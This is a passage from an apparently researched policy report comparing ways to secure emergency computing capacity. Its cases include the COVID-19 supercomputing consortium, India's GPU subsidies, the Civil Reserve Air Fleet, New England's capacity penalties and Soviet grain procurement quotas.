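Governments have also obtained scarce capacity without compelling anyone to supply it. In March 2020, American agencies, universities and technology companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers time on supercomputers and cloud services. *Using Bayesian Optimization to Accelerate Virtual Screening for the Discovery of Therapeutics* (2020), a paper on testing existing drugs against the coronavirus, lists the Department of Energy, NASA, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise among the early providers. The consortium had no formal partnership agreements, so no member was bound to supply a particular amount.

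By October 2021, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium had 43 members in several countries, with a combined speed of over 600 petaflops, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The council, which coordinates US federal science policy, did not state the number format. Supercomputer ratings normally use 64-bit arithmetic, and at that precision 600 petaflops equals about 17,600 H100s. If the figure were for 16-bit arithmetic, which Chinese statistics use, it would equal only about 600 H100s.

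### How the consortium matched projects to machines

Researchers applied through a single portal. Reviewers judged each proposal, the consortium matched the successful ones to suitable machines, and the providers helped the researchers get started. This process was running within a week because the consortium used the National Science Foundation's existing tools for reviewing proposals. The consortium reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects, which studied the virus's structure, searched for drugs, modelled the spread of infection and planned deliveries of medical supplies.

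Matching projects to machines was easier because there was no single very large request to fill. A hundred separate projects can run on a dozen kinds of machine, while a ministry that wants 16,000 connected chips needs one provider with the right site. Researchers still struggled to use unfamiliar systems. *Developing Distributed High-performance Computing Capabilities of an Open Science Platform* (Chard and Ozik, 2023), which draws on the team's work for public health officials during the pandemic, lists gaining access, adapting models to new machines and sharing data among the main difficulties.

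The council found that, without agreements on intellectual property, the consortium could support only research that its users would publish, so a company had little reason to bring a drug it hoped to patent. The consortium also could not support sensitive work on cybersecurity or defence. The council thought it would have done more for patients if it had involved the health and emergency agencies earlier.

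Diverting the machines to the pandemic also delayed other users' scientific work and added heavily to the workload of the staff who ran them. Much of the burden fell on the users whose work was delayed, as it does under a priority order.

### A reserve for the next emergency

The council's 2021 report is a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would settle these matters before a crisis. Agencies, universities and companies would sign agreements to provide computing, software, data and experts. A programme office would write the criteria for declaring the start and end of an emergency. It could also ask to activate the reserve in a crisis that met none of the criteria, but a separate federal body would have to approve the request.

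The office would hold at least one exercise a year to test the software and the connections between sites, and to introduce the people who run the machines to the epidemiologists or hurricane forecasters who might need them.

The council estimated that agencies would need about 20 percent more capacity than they use in normal times. It suggested that the government could pay for extra machines at publicly funded centres, which could use them for their own work until an emergency. The centres would then have to give up a much larger share of the whole system. Suppose a centre with 10,000 chips receives 2,000 more. Its scientists use all 12,000 in an ordinary year, but in a crisis the centre hands over 6,000, leaving them 4,000 fewer than before the scheme. The government avoids paying for idle machines, but other work still has to stop. The council did not say how large the emergency share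 should be.

Seven organisations and individuals answered the government's request for ideas. Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that each provider should decide what to contribute when it signed up, but should not be able to opt out once its resources matched a need in an active emergency. It also said that the crisis might disable some of the reserve's machines.

There is little sign that the government built the reserve. The council's next steps were to set up a group of agencies to study the details, hold events and contact other reserves. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) surveys the main American programmes that give researchers computing power and does not mention the reserve. Planning may have continued quietly, but a working reserve with yearly exercises would be hard to miss.

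The closest American programme in Nagar and Eaves's survey is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. In the pilot, 26 companies and nonprofits work with the government, and firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources. Nagar and Eaves put its capacity at about 3.77 quintillion operations per second and equate that to roughly 5,000 H100s, although at the chip's 16-bit speed it would be about 3,800. The pilot supports everyday research, and they think it is too small even for that.

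### India's subsidised chips

India pays private providers for computing time all year round. The IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), invites companies to bid to supply GPUs at an hourly price. Approved companies offer their chips through a public portal, where start-ups, researchers, students and government bodies apply for time. The state pays part of the price but does not buy the chips, according to *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* in The Indian Express.

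After three rounds of bidding, the average lowest bid was nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Singh's *India's AI compute race* reported in June 2026 that users pay about 65 rupees. If both averages cover the same mix of chips, the state pays a little over 40 percent of the bill. But bids vary by chip. An official gave the examples of lowest bids of 57 rupees for one Intel chip and 168 for one AMD chip.

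The scheme's published figures count different things:

| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| GPUs in the original target | 10,000 |
| GPUs that ten companies agreed to supply in the first round | 18,693 |
| GPUs "onboarded" by March 2026 | over 38,000 |
| GPUs the mission's chief executive expected by the end of 2026 | about 100,000 |
| Computing time approved for 237 projects by August 2026 | 9.3 million GPU-hours |

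TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) quotes a statement in which the ministry described GPUs as "onboarded", which could mean that the chips were running or that companies had promised them. The mission's chief executive spoke of 38,000 GPUs as installed. But in the first round the government approved companies to buy chips as well as supply them, so a company could be approved before it had any. None of the figures shows how many chips were working and available on a given day.

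The approved hours look small relative to the number of chips. Running continuously, 38,000 GPUs would provide all 9.3 million GPU-hours in about ten days. The 9.3 million figure comes from *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, and may leave out computing for the 20 Indian models that the mission is backing separately. Providers can have other customers, so the chips were not necessarily idle. But a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

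One reason is that many Indian companies adapt existing models, which takes far less computing than training large ones. The application process may also put people off. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that a first-come, first-served system could favour institutions whose staff are good at writing proposals. He wanted some researchers to receive a basic allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, argued for giving most of the chips to a few strong teams, because training an advanced model takes a great many at once.

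The government has responded by encouraging providers to sell computing abroad at commercial rates until Indian demand picks up. This should keep the providers in business, but if foreign customers sign long contracts, Indian applicants may find the chips taken when they need them. The scheme would then need a clause letting the government reclaim some of the chips.

In the latest round, which covers 10,000 new GPUs, the government will also buy five years of GPU time from the successful bidders and pass it on to applicants. If it buys every hour, 438 million GPU-hours at 115 rupees each would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the mission's budget. Providers would have a guaranteed buyer, and the government would pay for any hours that nobody used.

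### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet works

The council modelled its computing reserve partly on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines promise aircraft to the military. The fleet dates from the Korean War. In 1950 the military's transport service could assign only 100 of its 295 transports to the Pacific and had to charter 66 commercial aircraft. *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that delays in agreeing those contracts persuaded the government to settle terms in advance. The fleet operates under the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act (Congressional Research Service, *Afghanistan Evacuation*, 2021), but airlines join it by signing a contract.

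An airline in the international part of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet must pledge at least 40 percent of its suitable aircraft, with four flight crews for each, according to the 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's official description, *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (2021). In return it gets access to the military's peacetime charter business. GovConWire's *TRANSCOM awards $4B in international charter airlift services contract* (2024) describes the contract that ran to September 2026. In 1990, airlines that pledged more of the most useful aircraft, especially large cargo jets, received a larger share of the charter work.

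The airlines therefore do much of the military's routine flying. In 2024 they carried more than 90 percent of its passengers and 40 percent of its cargo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so in an emergency the military asks them for more of a service they already provide.

To get a contract, an airline must have provided comparable commercial service for a year and must pass an on-site inspection. A team of pilots and maintenance specialists examines its aircraft, training, crew qualifications and repair records. After that, officials review its safety, performance and finances every six months, inspect aircraft before flights and sometimes ride in the cockpit. The European data-centre database, by contrast, relied on operators' own figures.

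The military first asks for volunteers. If too few come forward, the head of its Transportation Command can activate the fleet in stages, with the approval of the defence secretary:

| Stage | Intended use | Aircraft available in July 1990, including earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| I | Minor regional crises and disaster relief | 38 |
| II | A major war | 187 |
| III | National mobilisation | 506 |

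The stages limit the damage to any one airline, because Stage I takes only a handful of aircraft from each. Airlines have 24, 48 or 72 hours to get ready, depending on the stage. They still operate their own aircraft, and the Air Mobility Command's 2025 fact sheet, *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, says they have a "first right of refusal based on operational risk". Hewlett Packard Enterprise's rule for the computing reserve would have been stricter.

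### The three activations

The military first activated the fleet in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and called up 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft. In January 1991, minutes after the air war began, it activated Stage II, which gave it access to 77 long-range passenger and 39 long-range cargo aircraft, although it did not need the extra passenger aircraft until it brought the troops home. Chenoweth found that commercial aircraft carried more than 60 percent of the troops and 25 percent of the cargo that travelled by air. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990* puts the cost at $1.4 billion for 5,460 missions, which moved 230,000 tons of cargo and 726,000 passengers.

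Chenoweth judged the operation a success, but the arrangements around the aircraft often failed. A large airliner cost over $100 million to replace, and commercial insurers raised their rates for flights to the Gulf. The government had two insurance programmes, but activating the fleet did not automatically start either one, and gaps in cover remained for months. Airline representatives blamed insurance for their reluctance to volunteer more aircraft at the start.

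Cargo caused other problems. Some airlines had little experience with hazardous materials, and few airports would accept flights carrying them. Ground crews often lacked up-to-date flight information, so pallets were not always ready or the right size for the aircraft that arrived. Several airlines laid plywood in passenger aircraft to carry freight, but loading by hand took so long that the military gave up the idea.

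The airlines also tried to influence the timing. When the military asked them in late 1990 how they would react to Stage II, they wanted to wait until the high demand for cargo flights during the Christmas season had passed. Some of the officials Chenoweth interviewed thought that lobbying had helped prevent a December activation. The Air Mobility Command replied that it had not needed the extra cargo aircraft until January.

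The first activation also lasted much longer than planned. The Pentagon had asked for aircraft for "several weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), but kept some of them for nine months. Within days of the activation, a senior vice-president of Federal Express warned that the military could not expect complex companies to "respond on short notice indefinitely".

The second activation was in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. The military called up 47 passenger aircraft and had authority to call 31 cargo aircraft, but FlightGlobal reported that military transports and volunteers were meeting the demand for cargo. Two months earlier the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had concluded that the fleet could respond as planned. It also advised the Pentagon to study what kinds of cargo the aircraft could carry and how many aircraft military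 bases could unload. The Pentagon did not follow that advice, according to GAO's *Military Readiness*.

In August 2021 the defence secretary activated Stage I for the evacuation of Afghanistan. The Department of Defense (2021) called on six airlines for 18 aircraft, which began flying the next day. Host explains in *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions* that they collected evacuees from safer places where military aircraft had already taken them. The airlines therefore avoided flying into Kabul, the most dangerous part of the operation.

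The fleet has shrunk since 2003, when Stage III would have supplied 927 aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Defense taps commercial aircraft for Middle East deployments* (2003). Airlines had pledged 553 aircraft in 2014, when they had to commit at least 30 percent of their suitable passenger aircraft and 15 percent of their cargo aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. By 2024 the total was 441, even though the minimum share had risen to 40 percent. In November 2026 the Air Force's mobility chief warned that manufacturers were building too few large aircraft, which could weaken the fleet further, according to Aviation Week's *USAF: Widebody Underproduction May Hamper Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

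### A proposal to treat data centres like airliners

Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, wants a similar arrangement for AI chips. Carroll (2026), in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*, argues that in a war the armed forces might need to retrain AI models quickly and could run out of chips cleared for classified work. These chips are kept in separate government-controlled data centres, which are staffed only by American citizens and are usually on military bases. Filling those centres with spare chips would be expensive, and many of the chips would go unused between crises.

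Carroll proposes that, under emergency conditions defined in advance, the military should be able to run classified work temporarily in commercial data centres. Software would control who could see the data and ensure that none of it remained afterwards. She notes that Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government information in this way. The government would fund research to extend the method to classified work, and would write contracts that let it call on commercial data centres as it calls on airlines.

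She concedes that software controls are not foolproof, but thinks that retraining a model in days instead of weeks could justify the risk. That may be true for some information, such as data that loses its value within a week, but it is harder to accept for secrets that must be kept for decades, because a foreign agent on the data centre's staff would need to succeed only once. Current rules forbid the arrangement, so a reserve for classified work would have to wait until the research succeeded and the rules changed, while a reserve for unclassified work could start much sooner.

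### Where chips differ from aircraft

In an earlier RAND study, *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (1990), Chenoweth considered whether the airline model would suit commercial satellites. She expected it to be difficult to give companies enough reason to join, fit commercial designs to military needs, and keep the reserve ready without driving participants away. A computing reserve would face the same three problems, and some would be worse.

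An airliner comes with a crew that can do the whole job, since flying soldiers to Germany is much like flying tourists there. A cloud provider's staff can keep the chips running, but the military's engineers have to get their model working on them, which could take weeks if the chips are unfamiliar.

Passengers also fit into almost any airliner, while cargo needs the right doors, floor and pallets. Running a finished model is more like carrying passengers, because several providers can share the work. Training a large model is more like moving a tank, which will not fit in most aircraft, however many are available. Carroll is mainly concerned with retraining, so a pledge of thousands of chips would be of little use to her unless they were connected and of a suitable type.

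An airliner is empty after every flight, but a rented chip may be in the middle of a customer's work. The provider would have to save that work, clear the machines, load the military's data, and clear them again afterward. A customer training a model could resume from the saved copy, but one running a hospital's booking system might need another provider within minutes.

Peacetime business would also be a weaker incentive for compute providers than for airlines. The charter contract was worth up to $4 billion over its term, while Carroll cites an estimate of $320 billion for spending on AI hardware in 2025 alone. A provider that can sell all its capacity has little need for military customers. Chenoweth suggested rewarding airlines with access to foreign routes and military airfields when charter work declined. The equivalent for a data centre might be a faster grid connection or a site on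 government land.

War also reduced demand for commercial flights in 1990, which left some airlines with spare aircraft. But a war or a large cyberattack might well increase demand for computing, so the government would call on its reserve just when banks, hospitals and other ministries also needed more capacity.

Settling the terms in advance would transfer better to computing capacity. The provider in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips at four sites, might pledge 10,000 connected H100s that it normally uses for its own research. The contract could specify the network, the software, the security checks and a 48-hour deadline. In an emergency the provider would pause its own experiments, whereas under a priority order it could choose to displace its customers instead.

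The government could test the pledge once a year by running a real job on the chips. If only 9,200 of them worked together, both sides would find out before a crisis. An airline that breaks its promises to the reserve mainly stands to lose its peacetime government business. A large cloud provider might not miss that business much, so its contract might also need a financial penalty, like those some electricity markets impose on power stations.

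## Capacity supply obligations in electricity markets

In New England, power stations earn money for being available as well as for the electricity they generate, and they can lose the availability payments if they fail to deliver in a shortage. ISO New England, the nonprofit that runs the grid and wholesale electricity markets in six states, administers the scheme. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, must approve its rules.

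### Why some grids pay for availability

A grid has to match supply to demand every second and can store only a little electricity, so it needs some plants that run on just a few very hot or cold days. Suppose such a plant can produce 100 megawatts, costs $3 million a year to staff and maintain, and runs for 50 hours a year. It sells 5,000 megawatt-hours, so it has to earn $600 per megawatt-hour above the cost of fuel. ISO New England's Internal Market Monitor's *Spring 2026 Quarterly Markets Report* (2026) reports an average real-time price of $47.54 per megawatt-hour that spring.

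Electricity prices rise far above the average in a shortage, and Texas relies mainly on those spikes to keep rarely used plants open. But the spikes are irregular, and price caps limit them, so an owner may close a plant that the grid will need later. A capacity market adds a steady payment to plant owners. New England's capacity market cost $266 million in spring 2026, 15 percent of the wholesale cost of electricity.

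### From the auction to the bill

A capacity supply obligation is a paid commitment to provide a stated number of megawatts when the region runs short. To decide whether an owner qualifies, ISO New England first reviews how much the plant can deliver. ISO New England (2018) told FERC that it monitors the progress of plants that are not yet built and can step in if one seems unlikely to be ready.

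The auction then runs in rounds until the capacity on offer matches the region's demand curve. According to FERC, plants that offered below the final price receive an obligation and a monthly base payment. The auction for June 2026 to May 2027 bought 31,370 megawatts at $2.59 per kilowatt per month, according to Daily Energy Insider's *ISO New England’s capacity auction meets peak demand requirements*. At that price, a 100-megawatt obligation pays $259,000 a month, or about $3.1 million a year.

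ISO New England has held its capacity auctions more than three years before the year they cover. Future auctions will take place about a month before that year (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Tariff Revisions for ISO-NE Prompt Capacity Market*, 2026), starting in 2028 (ISO New England, *FERC accepts ISO-NE’s 1st batch of capacity market reforms*, 2026). Developers will have less warning of what the region needs, but owners will know by then whether their plants work, so the capacity they sell should be closer to what they can deliver.

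During the year, the holder must offer its capacity in the daily energy market, so it cannot take the base payment and keep the plant out of use. It must also demonstrate the plant's output in tests. Gas turbines lose power in hot, humid air, so a test on a cool morning overstates what they can produce in a heatwave. If a plant breaks down, its owner can transfer all or part of the obligation to another plant.

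Penalties apply only during a "capacity scarcity condition", which *Settlements Forum 2026 Q2* (Tessicini, 2026) defines as any five-minute interval in which a shortage of reserve capacity pushes its price to a preset penalty level. ISO New England keeps this reserve in case a large plant suddenly fails. The condition can occur without any customer losing power. It occurred on seven days between June 2018, when the present penalties began, and June 2026.

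Meters record each plant's output, but settling the bills takes months. After a shortage on 23 November 2025, the first bill came out in December, and the timetable allowed for corrections in April and October 2026. Owners also have to show that they could pay any penalties. ISO New England (2024) proposed requiring extra financial security, starting in 2025–26, from suppliers without enough cash to cover possible penalties.

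Even with accurate meters, the operator can penalise a supplier for following its instructions. ISO New England once told a hydroelectric unit called Harris 2 to produce less than it could, then penalised it for underperforming during a shortage that coincided with the instruction. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants ISO-NE Waiver in Capacity Scarcity Penalty Case* (2025), the operator itself asked FERC for permission to return the money to the unit's owner, Brookfield, and FERC agreed.

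### Why a 100-megawatt plant counts for less

A plant's accredited capacity is the amount its owner may sell in the auction. The grid operator calculates it under rules that FERC approves and usually sets it below the plant's rated output, because plants break down, run out of fuel or depend on the weather. If a 100-megawatt plant is out of order a tenth of the time, a simple method would credit it with 90 megawatts.

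Rating plants by their individual outage records works badly when plants fail together. If ten plants each fail a tenth of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten are out at once is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one gas pipeline and fail only when it does, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, each plant's record shows the same failure rate of one in ten.

The value of solar power also depends on the rest of the system. The *2025 Assessment of the ISO New England Electricity Markets* (2026), by ISO-NE's External Market Monitor, an independent firm, notes that the hour of highest demand moved to between six and seven in the evening in 2025. Solar panels on homes and businesses had reduced demand earlier in the day but produced little by then. Another solar farm would therefore contribute less to meeting the evening peak than its rating suggests.

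The monitor recommends "marginal" accreditation, which credits a plant with the amount that one more unit of its type would contribute when supply is tight. ISO New England (2026) plans to do this using outage records, generation patterns and limits on stored energy. A battery that runs for two hours would get less credit than one that runs for eight. Owners would also have a reason to fix unreliable plants before the next auction instead of waiting for a penalty.

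### What a missed hour costs

For one hour of scarcity, New England's performance payment is

payment = rate × (actual output − obligation × balancing ratio).

Actual output includes energy and reserves. The balancing ratio is the energy and reserves the system needs divided by the total capacity under obligation. Each plant has to provide its obligation multiplied by this ratio, so at a ratio of 0.8, a plant with a 100-megawatt obligation has to provide 80 megawatts.

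The rate for June 2026 to May 2027 is $9,337 per megawatt-hour, according to Tessicini's presentation in June. If the plant delivers 50 megawatts, its payment is

$9,337 × (50 − 100 × 0.8) = −$280,110.

The owner loses more than a month's base pay in an hour. The rate may have changed since June. Geissler (2026), in *Pay-For-Performance Revisions*, proposed on ISO New England's behalf to cut it to $3,500 from 1 September 2026, but it is unclear whether FERC has approved the cut. The same plant would fare as follows at each rate:

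| Output in the hour | Payment at $9,337 | Payment at $3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 megawatts | −$746,960 | −$280,000 |
| 50 megawatts | −$280,110 | −$105,000 |
| 80 megawatts | $0 | $0 |
| 100 megawatts | +$186,740 | +$70,000 |

The charges fund the bonuses, which also go to plants that deliver without an obligation. Monthly and annual caps limit each owner's losses, and the other holders of obligations cover whatever a capped owner does not pay.

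On 24 June 2025, during a heatwave, New England was short of reserves for more than three hours. ISO New England's *Summer 2025 recap* (2025) reports that nobody lost power and that charges came to about $97.1 million. ISO New England told FERC that for nearly all of that time the region needed more energy and reserves than the capacity it had bought, so the balancing ratio rose above one. At a ratio of 1.1, a plant that had sold 100 MW and delivered all of it would owe $93,370 an hour.

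After generators complained, FERC told ISO New England to cap its Pay-for-Performance balancing ratio at 1.0, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Directs ISO-NE to Cap Pay-for-Performance Balancing Ratio at 1.0* (2026). ISO New England says the cap brings charges into line with obligations, in draft minutes from NEPOOL (2026), the association of companies that trade in these markets. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., already had such a cap.

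### Winter Storm Elliott

PJM introduced heavy penalties after about 22 percent of its generating capacity failed in the cold of January 2014. Winter Storm Elliott tested those penalties from 23 to 25 December 2022, when temperatures fell quickly over a holiday weekend. At worst, 24 percent of capacity was unexpectedly out of service, and gas plants accounted for about 70 percent of those failures, according to Utility Dive.

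The American Public Power Association reports that PJM still avoided power cuts and at times sent electricity to neighbouring grids, although it had to use emergency procedures and ask the public to use less electricity. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* quotes PJM manager Donnie Bielak, who said the power-plant failures were "unacceptably high" and came at the worst possible time.

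PJM first estimated the penalties at up to $2 billion, then at about $1.8 billion. Roughly 750 plants and other suppliers faced them and stood to lose 83 percent of their capacity payments for that year. Many owners challenged the charges, and a settlement that FERC approved in December 2023 reduced them by almost a third, to about $1.2 billion.

The settlement ended most of the dispute over the bill, but it may also have taught owners that they can negotiate a very large penalty down. PJM has since changed its rules in several ways:

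- In 2023 it narrowed the emergencies that count towards penalties.
- From the 2025–26 year it adopted marginal accreditation and tougher tests.
- In June 2026 FERC accepted a rule for customers that PJM pays to cut their demand, covering events too mild to trigger the usual penalties. FERC (2026) records PJM's finding that these customers had performed worse than expected despite the tougher tests.

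In February 2024, FERC rejected other proposals from PJM, which covered penalties and price limits for sellers. It upheld that decision in 2025 but said PJM could try again, according to FERC's *Summaries September 2025 Commission Meeting* (2025).

Penalties can push owners to maintain their plants, but they cannot make up for plants that have not been built. PJM now has this more basic problem, because its July 2026 auction bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) attributes the shortfall largely to growing demand from users such as data centres. PJM planned a one-off purchase of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years, but FERC suspended it until 28 February 2027.

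### Whether penalties make the grid more reliable

Geissler cites a 2022 review in which ISO New England found that its penalties had materially improved performance. More plants could burn a second fuel, usually oil, if gas ran out, and plants were available more often and started more reliably. The operator was judging its own scheme, and rising energy prices in shortages also reward plants that run. Even so, these are the investments the penalties were meant to encourage. The penalty rate was $3,500 at the time, so the review is better evidence for having a penalty than for nearly tripling it.

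Suppliers' response in June 2025 also counts in the scheme's favour. ISO New England found that they provided on average 3,972 megawatts more than their obligations, and some had no obligation.

The evidence from PJM is weaker. Its plants failed at about the same rate in 2022 as in 2014, despite the penalties. They did much better in a cold spell in January 2024, when outages peaked at 16,119 megawatts. But PA Environment Digest (2024) reports that fewer gas wells froze and pipelines had fewer problems that time, and plant owners do not control either.

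Critics say that high penalties also raise what customers pay, because an owner that fears a large loss will ask for more in the auction. The owner may also close a plant that would have helped in most shortages. The external monitor argues that New England's rate creates "outsized risks from modest shortages". ISO New England's *Internal Market Monitor issues fall 2025 report* (2026) recounts that the region lost 900 megawatts of generation on 23 November 2025 and was short of reserves for 30 minutes. At a ratio of 0.8, a 100-megawatt plant that was out for that half hour would have owed about $373,000, more than a month's base pay.

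PJM's market monitor told FERC that PJM's penalties undermine reliability, according to RTO Insider's *performance payment rate (PPR)*. The monitor proposed basing them on what plants earn for capacity.

The size of the penalty matters most for investments that pay off rarely. Suppose a 100-megawatt gas plant expects to lose its fuel supply during one hour of shortage a year, and a backup oil tank would cost $800,000 a year. Geissler estimates that supplying power in a shortage is worth about $12,000 per megawatt-hour at the $9,337 penalty rate, including the energy price, and about $6,000 at the $3,500 rate. Before the cost of oil, the tank would earn $1.2 million a year at the higher rate and $600,000 at the lower one, so the owner would buy it only at the higher rate.

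Whether the tank is worth its cost to customers depends on how severe the shortage is in that hour. If the plant prevents a blackout, $800,000 may be cheap, but if it only tops up reserves for half an hour, customers get very little for their money. The monitor therefore recommends a rate that rises with the size of the shortage, up to a reasonable estimate of what a power cut costs customers. This is better than a single rate of either $3,500 or $9,337, although owners would find it harder to predict what they might owe.

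### What would carry over to computing

Computing time resembles electricity in that nobody can store it for later and a provider can meter what it delivers. A government could therefore pay a monthly fee for pledged chips and, instead of relying on the threat of lost business as the Civil Reserve Air Fleet does, use New England's formula when it called on them. Suppose a provider pledges 10,000 chips, the emergency requires 80 percent of all pledged chips, and the provider delivers 5,000. At a penalty of $20 per chip-hour, it would owe

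$20 × (10,000 × 0.8 − 5,000) = $60,000 an hour.

The penalty has to be well above the market price of computing in a shortage, or the provider will earn more by selling its capacity to someone else and paying the penalty.

The formula assumes that units are interchangeable. Electricity from a dam and a gas plant meets this assumption once it is on the grid, so a distant power station can replace one that fails if the transmission lines have room. Unused chips scattered across several sites, as in the ministry's request for 16,000, cannot replace each other in that way, so the formula would have to count only deliverable capacity as output.

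Computing also has no equivalent of a grid operator. ISO New England sees demand across its region, tells plants when to run and can identify a shortage from its own reserve prices. No organisation sees total demand for computing or can move work freely between providers, so a government would have to write its own definition of an emergency. It would also need outage records to accredit providers, and few providers publish them.

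Responsibility for failures would be harder to assign than it was for Harris 2. If a ministry's model ran badly, the provider could blame the ministry's software, and the ministry could blame the provider's machines. Testing the pledged chips each year with the ministry's own software would prevent many of these disputes.

A computing reserve would also depend on the grid. In another storm like Elliott, PJM might need data centres to use less power when a government wanted them to do more work. PJM's plans from July 2026 include a registry of large electricity users and rules for cutting their supply, so a computing contract would have to settle in advance whether a provider owes a penalty when the grid operator cuts its power.

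## Compulsory grain deliveries and purchase contracts in the Soviet Union and China

Peasants in the Soviet Union and China usually had to supply grain to the state, whereas the owner of a power station in New England can choose whether to sell a capacity obligation. Soviet and Chinese officials often estimated the crop before anyone had weighed it, while meters record what a power station delivers. Both states needed grain to feed their cities and pay for industry, and both paid little for it. The amount a village owed generally depended on how much officials believed it had grown, and almost everyone who reported a figure had something to gain from misstating it.

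### Requisition and the tax that replaced it

In January 1919, during the civil war, the Bolshevik government introduced grain quotas. Officials divided the amount the army and the cities needed among the provinces, which divided their shares among districts and villages. A village owed its share however much it had harvested. Armed detachments searched barns, and the state paid in money that bought almost nothing. Peasants hid grain and sowed less, since collectors were likely to take whatever the peasants grew beyond their own needs.

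*Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (Bernstein 1984) traces the later hostility between the Soviet state and the peasantry partly to these years. The Bolsheviks assumed that the villages held a large surplus, and their organisation there was weak.

In March 1921, after peasant revolts, the Communist Party replaced requisition with a tax in kind, paid in produce. It aimed to collect 240 million poods of grain (about 3.9 million tonnes), down from 423 million under the last requisition. The Party announced the tax before the spring sowing and let households keep or sell the rest of the crop. The tax depended on a household's land, so peasants still had a reason to hide fields from the assessor, but they no longer had a reason to leave them unsown.

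### Contracts that a village could not refuse

By 1924 Soviet peasants paid their tax in money, and the state had to buy most of its grain. Late in the decade the state offered too little, so peasants held back their grain, and in early 1928 officials began seizing stocks. That year they also expanded the gentler method of advance contracts. A village promised to sell part of its next harvest at the state's price, and in return the state promised credit, seed or tools in the spring.

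The officials who offered these contracts had to meet procurement targets. From 1929, a village assembly's vote for a contract bound every household, including those that had voted against it. Officials put heavy pressure on the assemblies and could treat a refusal as political resistance. As the state forced peasants into collective farms, it instead signed the contracts with the farms, which were under party control and could hardly refuse. The state often failed to send the promised goods, and villages had no practical way to enforce the contracts.

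Soviet farms that fulfilled their contracts could still be made to deliver more grain. Bernstein found that before 1933 there was no limit on the grain the state could take. If a district fell short, officials demanded more from the farms that had already delivered. State procurement almost doubled between 1927 and the early 1930s, while output fell.

### The search for hidden grain in 1932

In the spring of 1932, after a hungry winter, the Soviet leadership cut the year's procurement target from 29.5 million tonnes to 18 million and let peasants sell grain freely once they had met their obligations. Peasants and many local leaders then fed the villages first, paying farm members in grain before delivering to the state and hiding some of the crop. From August to October the state collected 129 million poods in Ukraine, less than half of the 283 million collected in the same months of 1931.

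The shortfall was due partly to a poor harvest and partly to concealment. Bernstein mentions lower yields and late threshing, but considers evasion the main reason. Stalin treated the shortfall as sabotage, and wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the grain growers were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet rule.

The Soviet state had already introduced the death penalty for stealing grain from collective farms. It now cut off trade with villages that missed their quotas and sent in teams from outside to search for grain. Some teams took the seed for the next crop. Lev Kopelev, a writer who joined the searches as a young man, quotes a Ukrainian village chairman whose farm had exceeded its quota: "So they sent us extra plans. One after the other." When a party secretary from Kharkiv reported famine, Stalin accused him of inventing a tale to frighten the leadership.

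Estimates of the deaths in 1932 and 1933 range from 1 million to 10 million, with many between 5 and 7 million. Historians still disagree over whether Stalin meant to starve the peasants, particularly in Ukraine, or was willing to let them die to get the grain. In either case, the earlier evasion made it easy for officials to dismiss a starving village's report as another trick.

### A fixed rate per hectare

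A decree of January 1933 replaced the contracts with compulsory deliveries, which had the force of a tax. Each collective farm owed a set amount of grain for every hectare in its sowing plan, and the rates varied by region. Local officials could not lawfully add to the quota. A farm that missed a deadline faced a fine equal to the market value of the missing grain.

Basing deliveries on area was sensible, because an inspector can measure a field more easily than a harvest, and a farm that grew more per hectare would owe no more. But the area rule covered only part of what farms handed over. Collective farms also had to give a share of their crop to the machine-tractor stations, state depots, in return for ploughing and harvesting, and the amount depended on the yield. Officials also kept using yield estimates to plan each year's procurement.

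### Counting the crop before the harvest

The estimate that mattered most was the "biological yield", the grain standing in the field just before harvest. The "barn yield" is what remains after reaping, carting and threshing. The difference could be very large. Il’inykh (2022), in *Организация урожайной статистики зерновых культур в Сибири в 1930-е годы*, a study of Siberian harvest statistics, gives the example of a state farm that threshed 6.3 centners of grain per hectare before snow fell in October 1932 and only 3.6 by the end of December. (A centner is 100 kilograms.)

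From 1933 a Central State Commission, which answered directly to the government, oversaw the crop estimates. Its staff could lay a wooden frame one metre square on a field, cut the ears inside it, dry them and weigh the grain. Il’inykh's archival work shows that these frames were only a supplementary check, though historians have often treated them as the basis of the new statistics. In Western Siberia inspectors used them on about 5 percent of collective farms, and only for the two main grains. Elsewhere, officials judged the crop by eye.

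Each office could then correct the figure it received from below. Il’inykh traces how the estimate for Western Siberia changed in 1933:

| Who gave the figure | Centners per hectare |
|---|---|
| Collective farms, mid-August | 7.5 |
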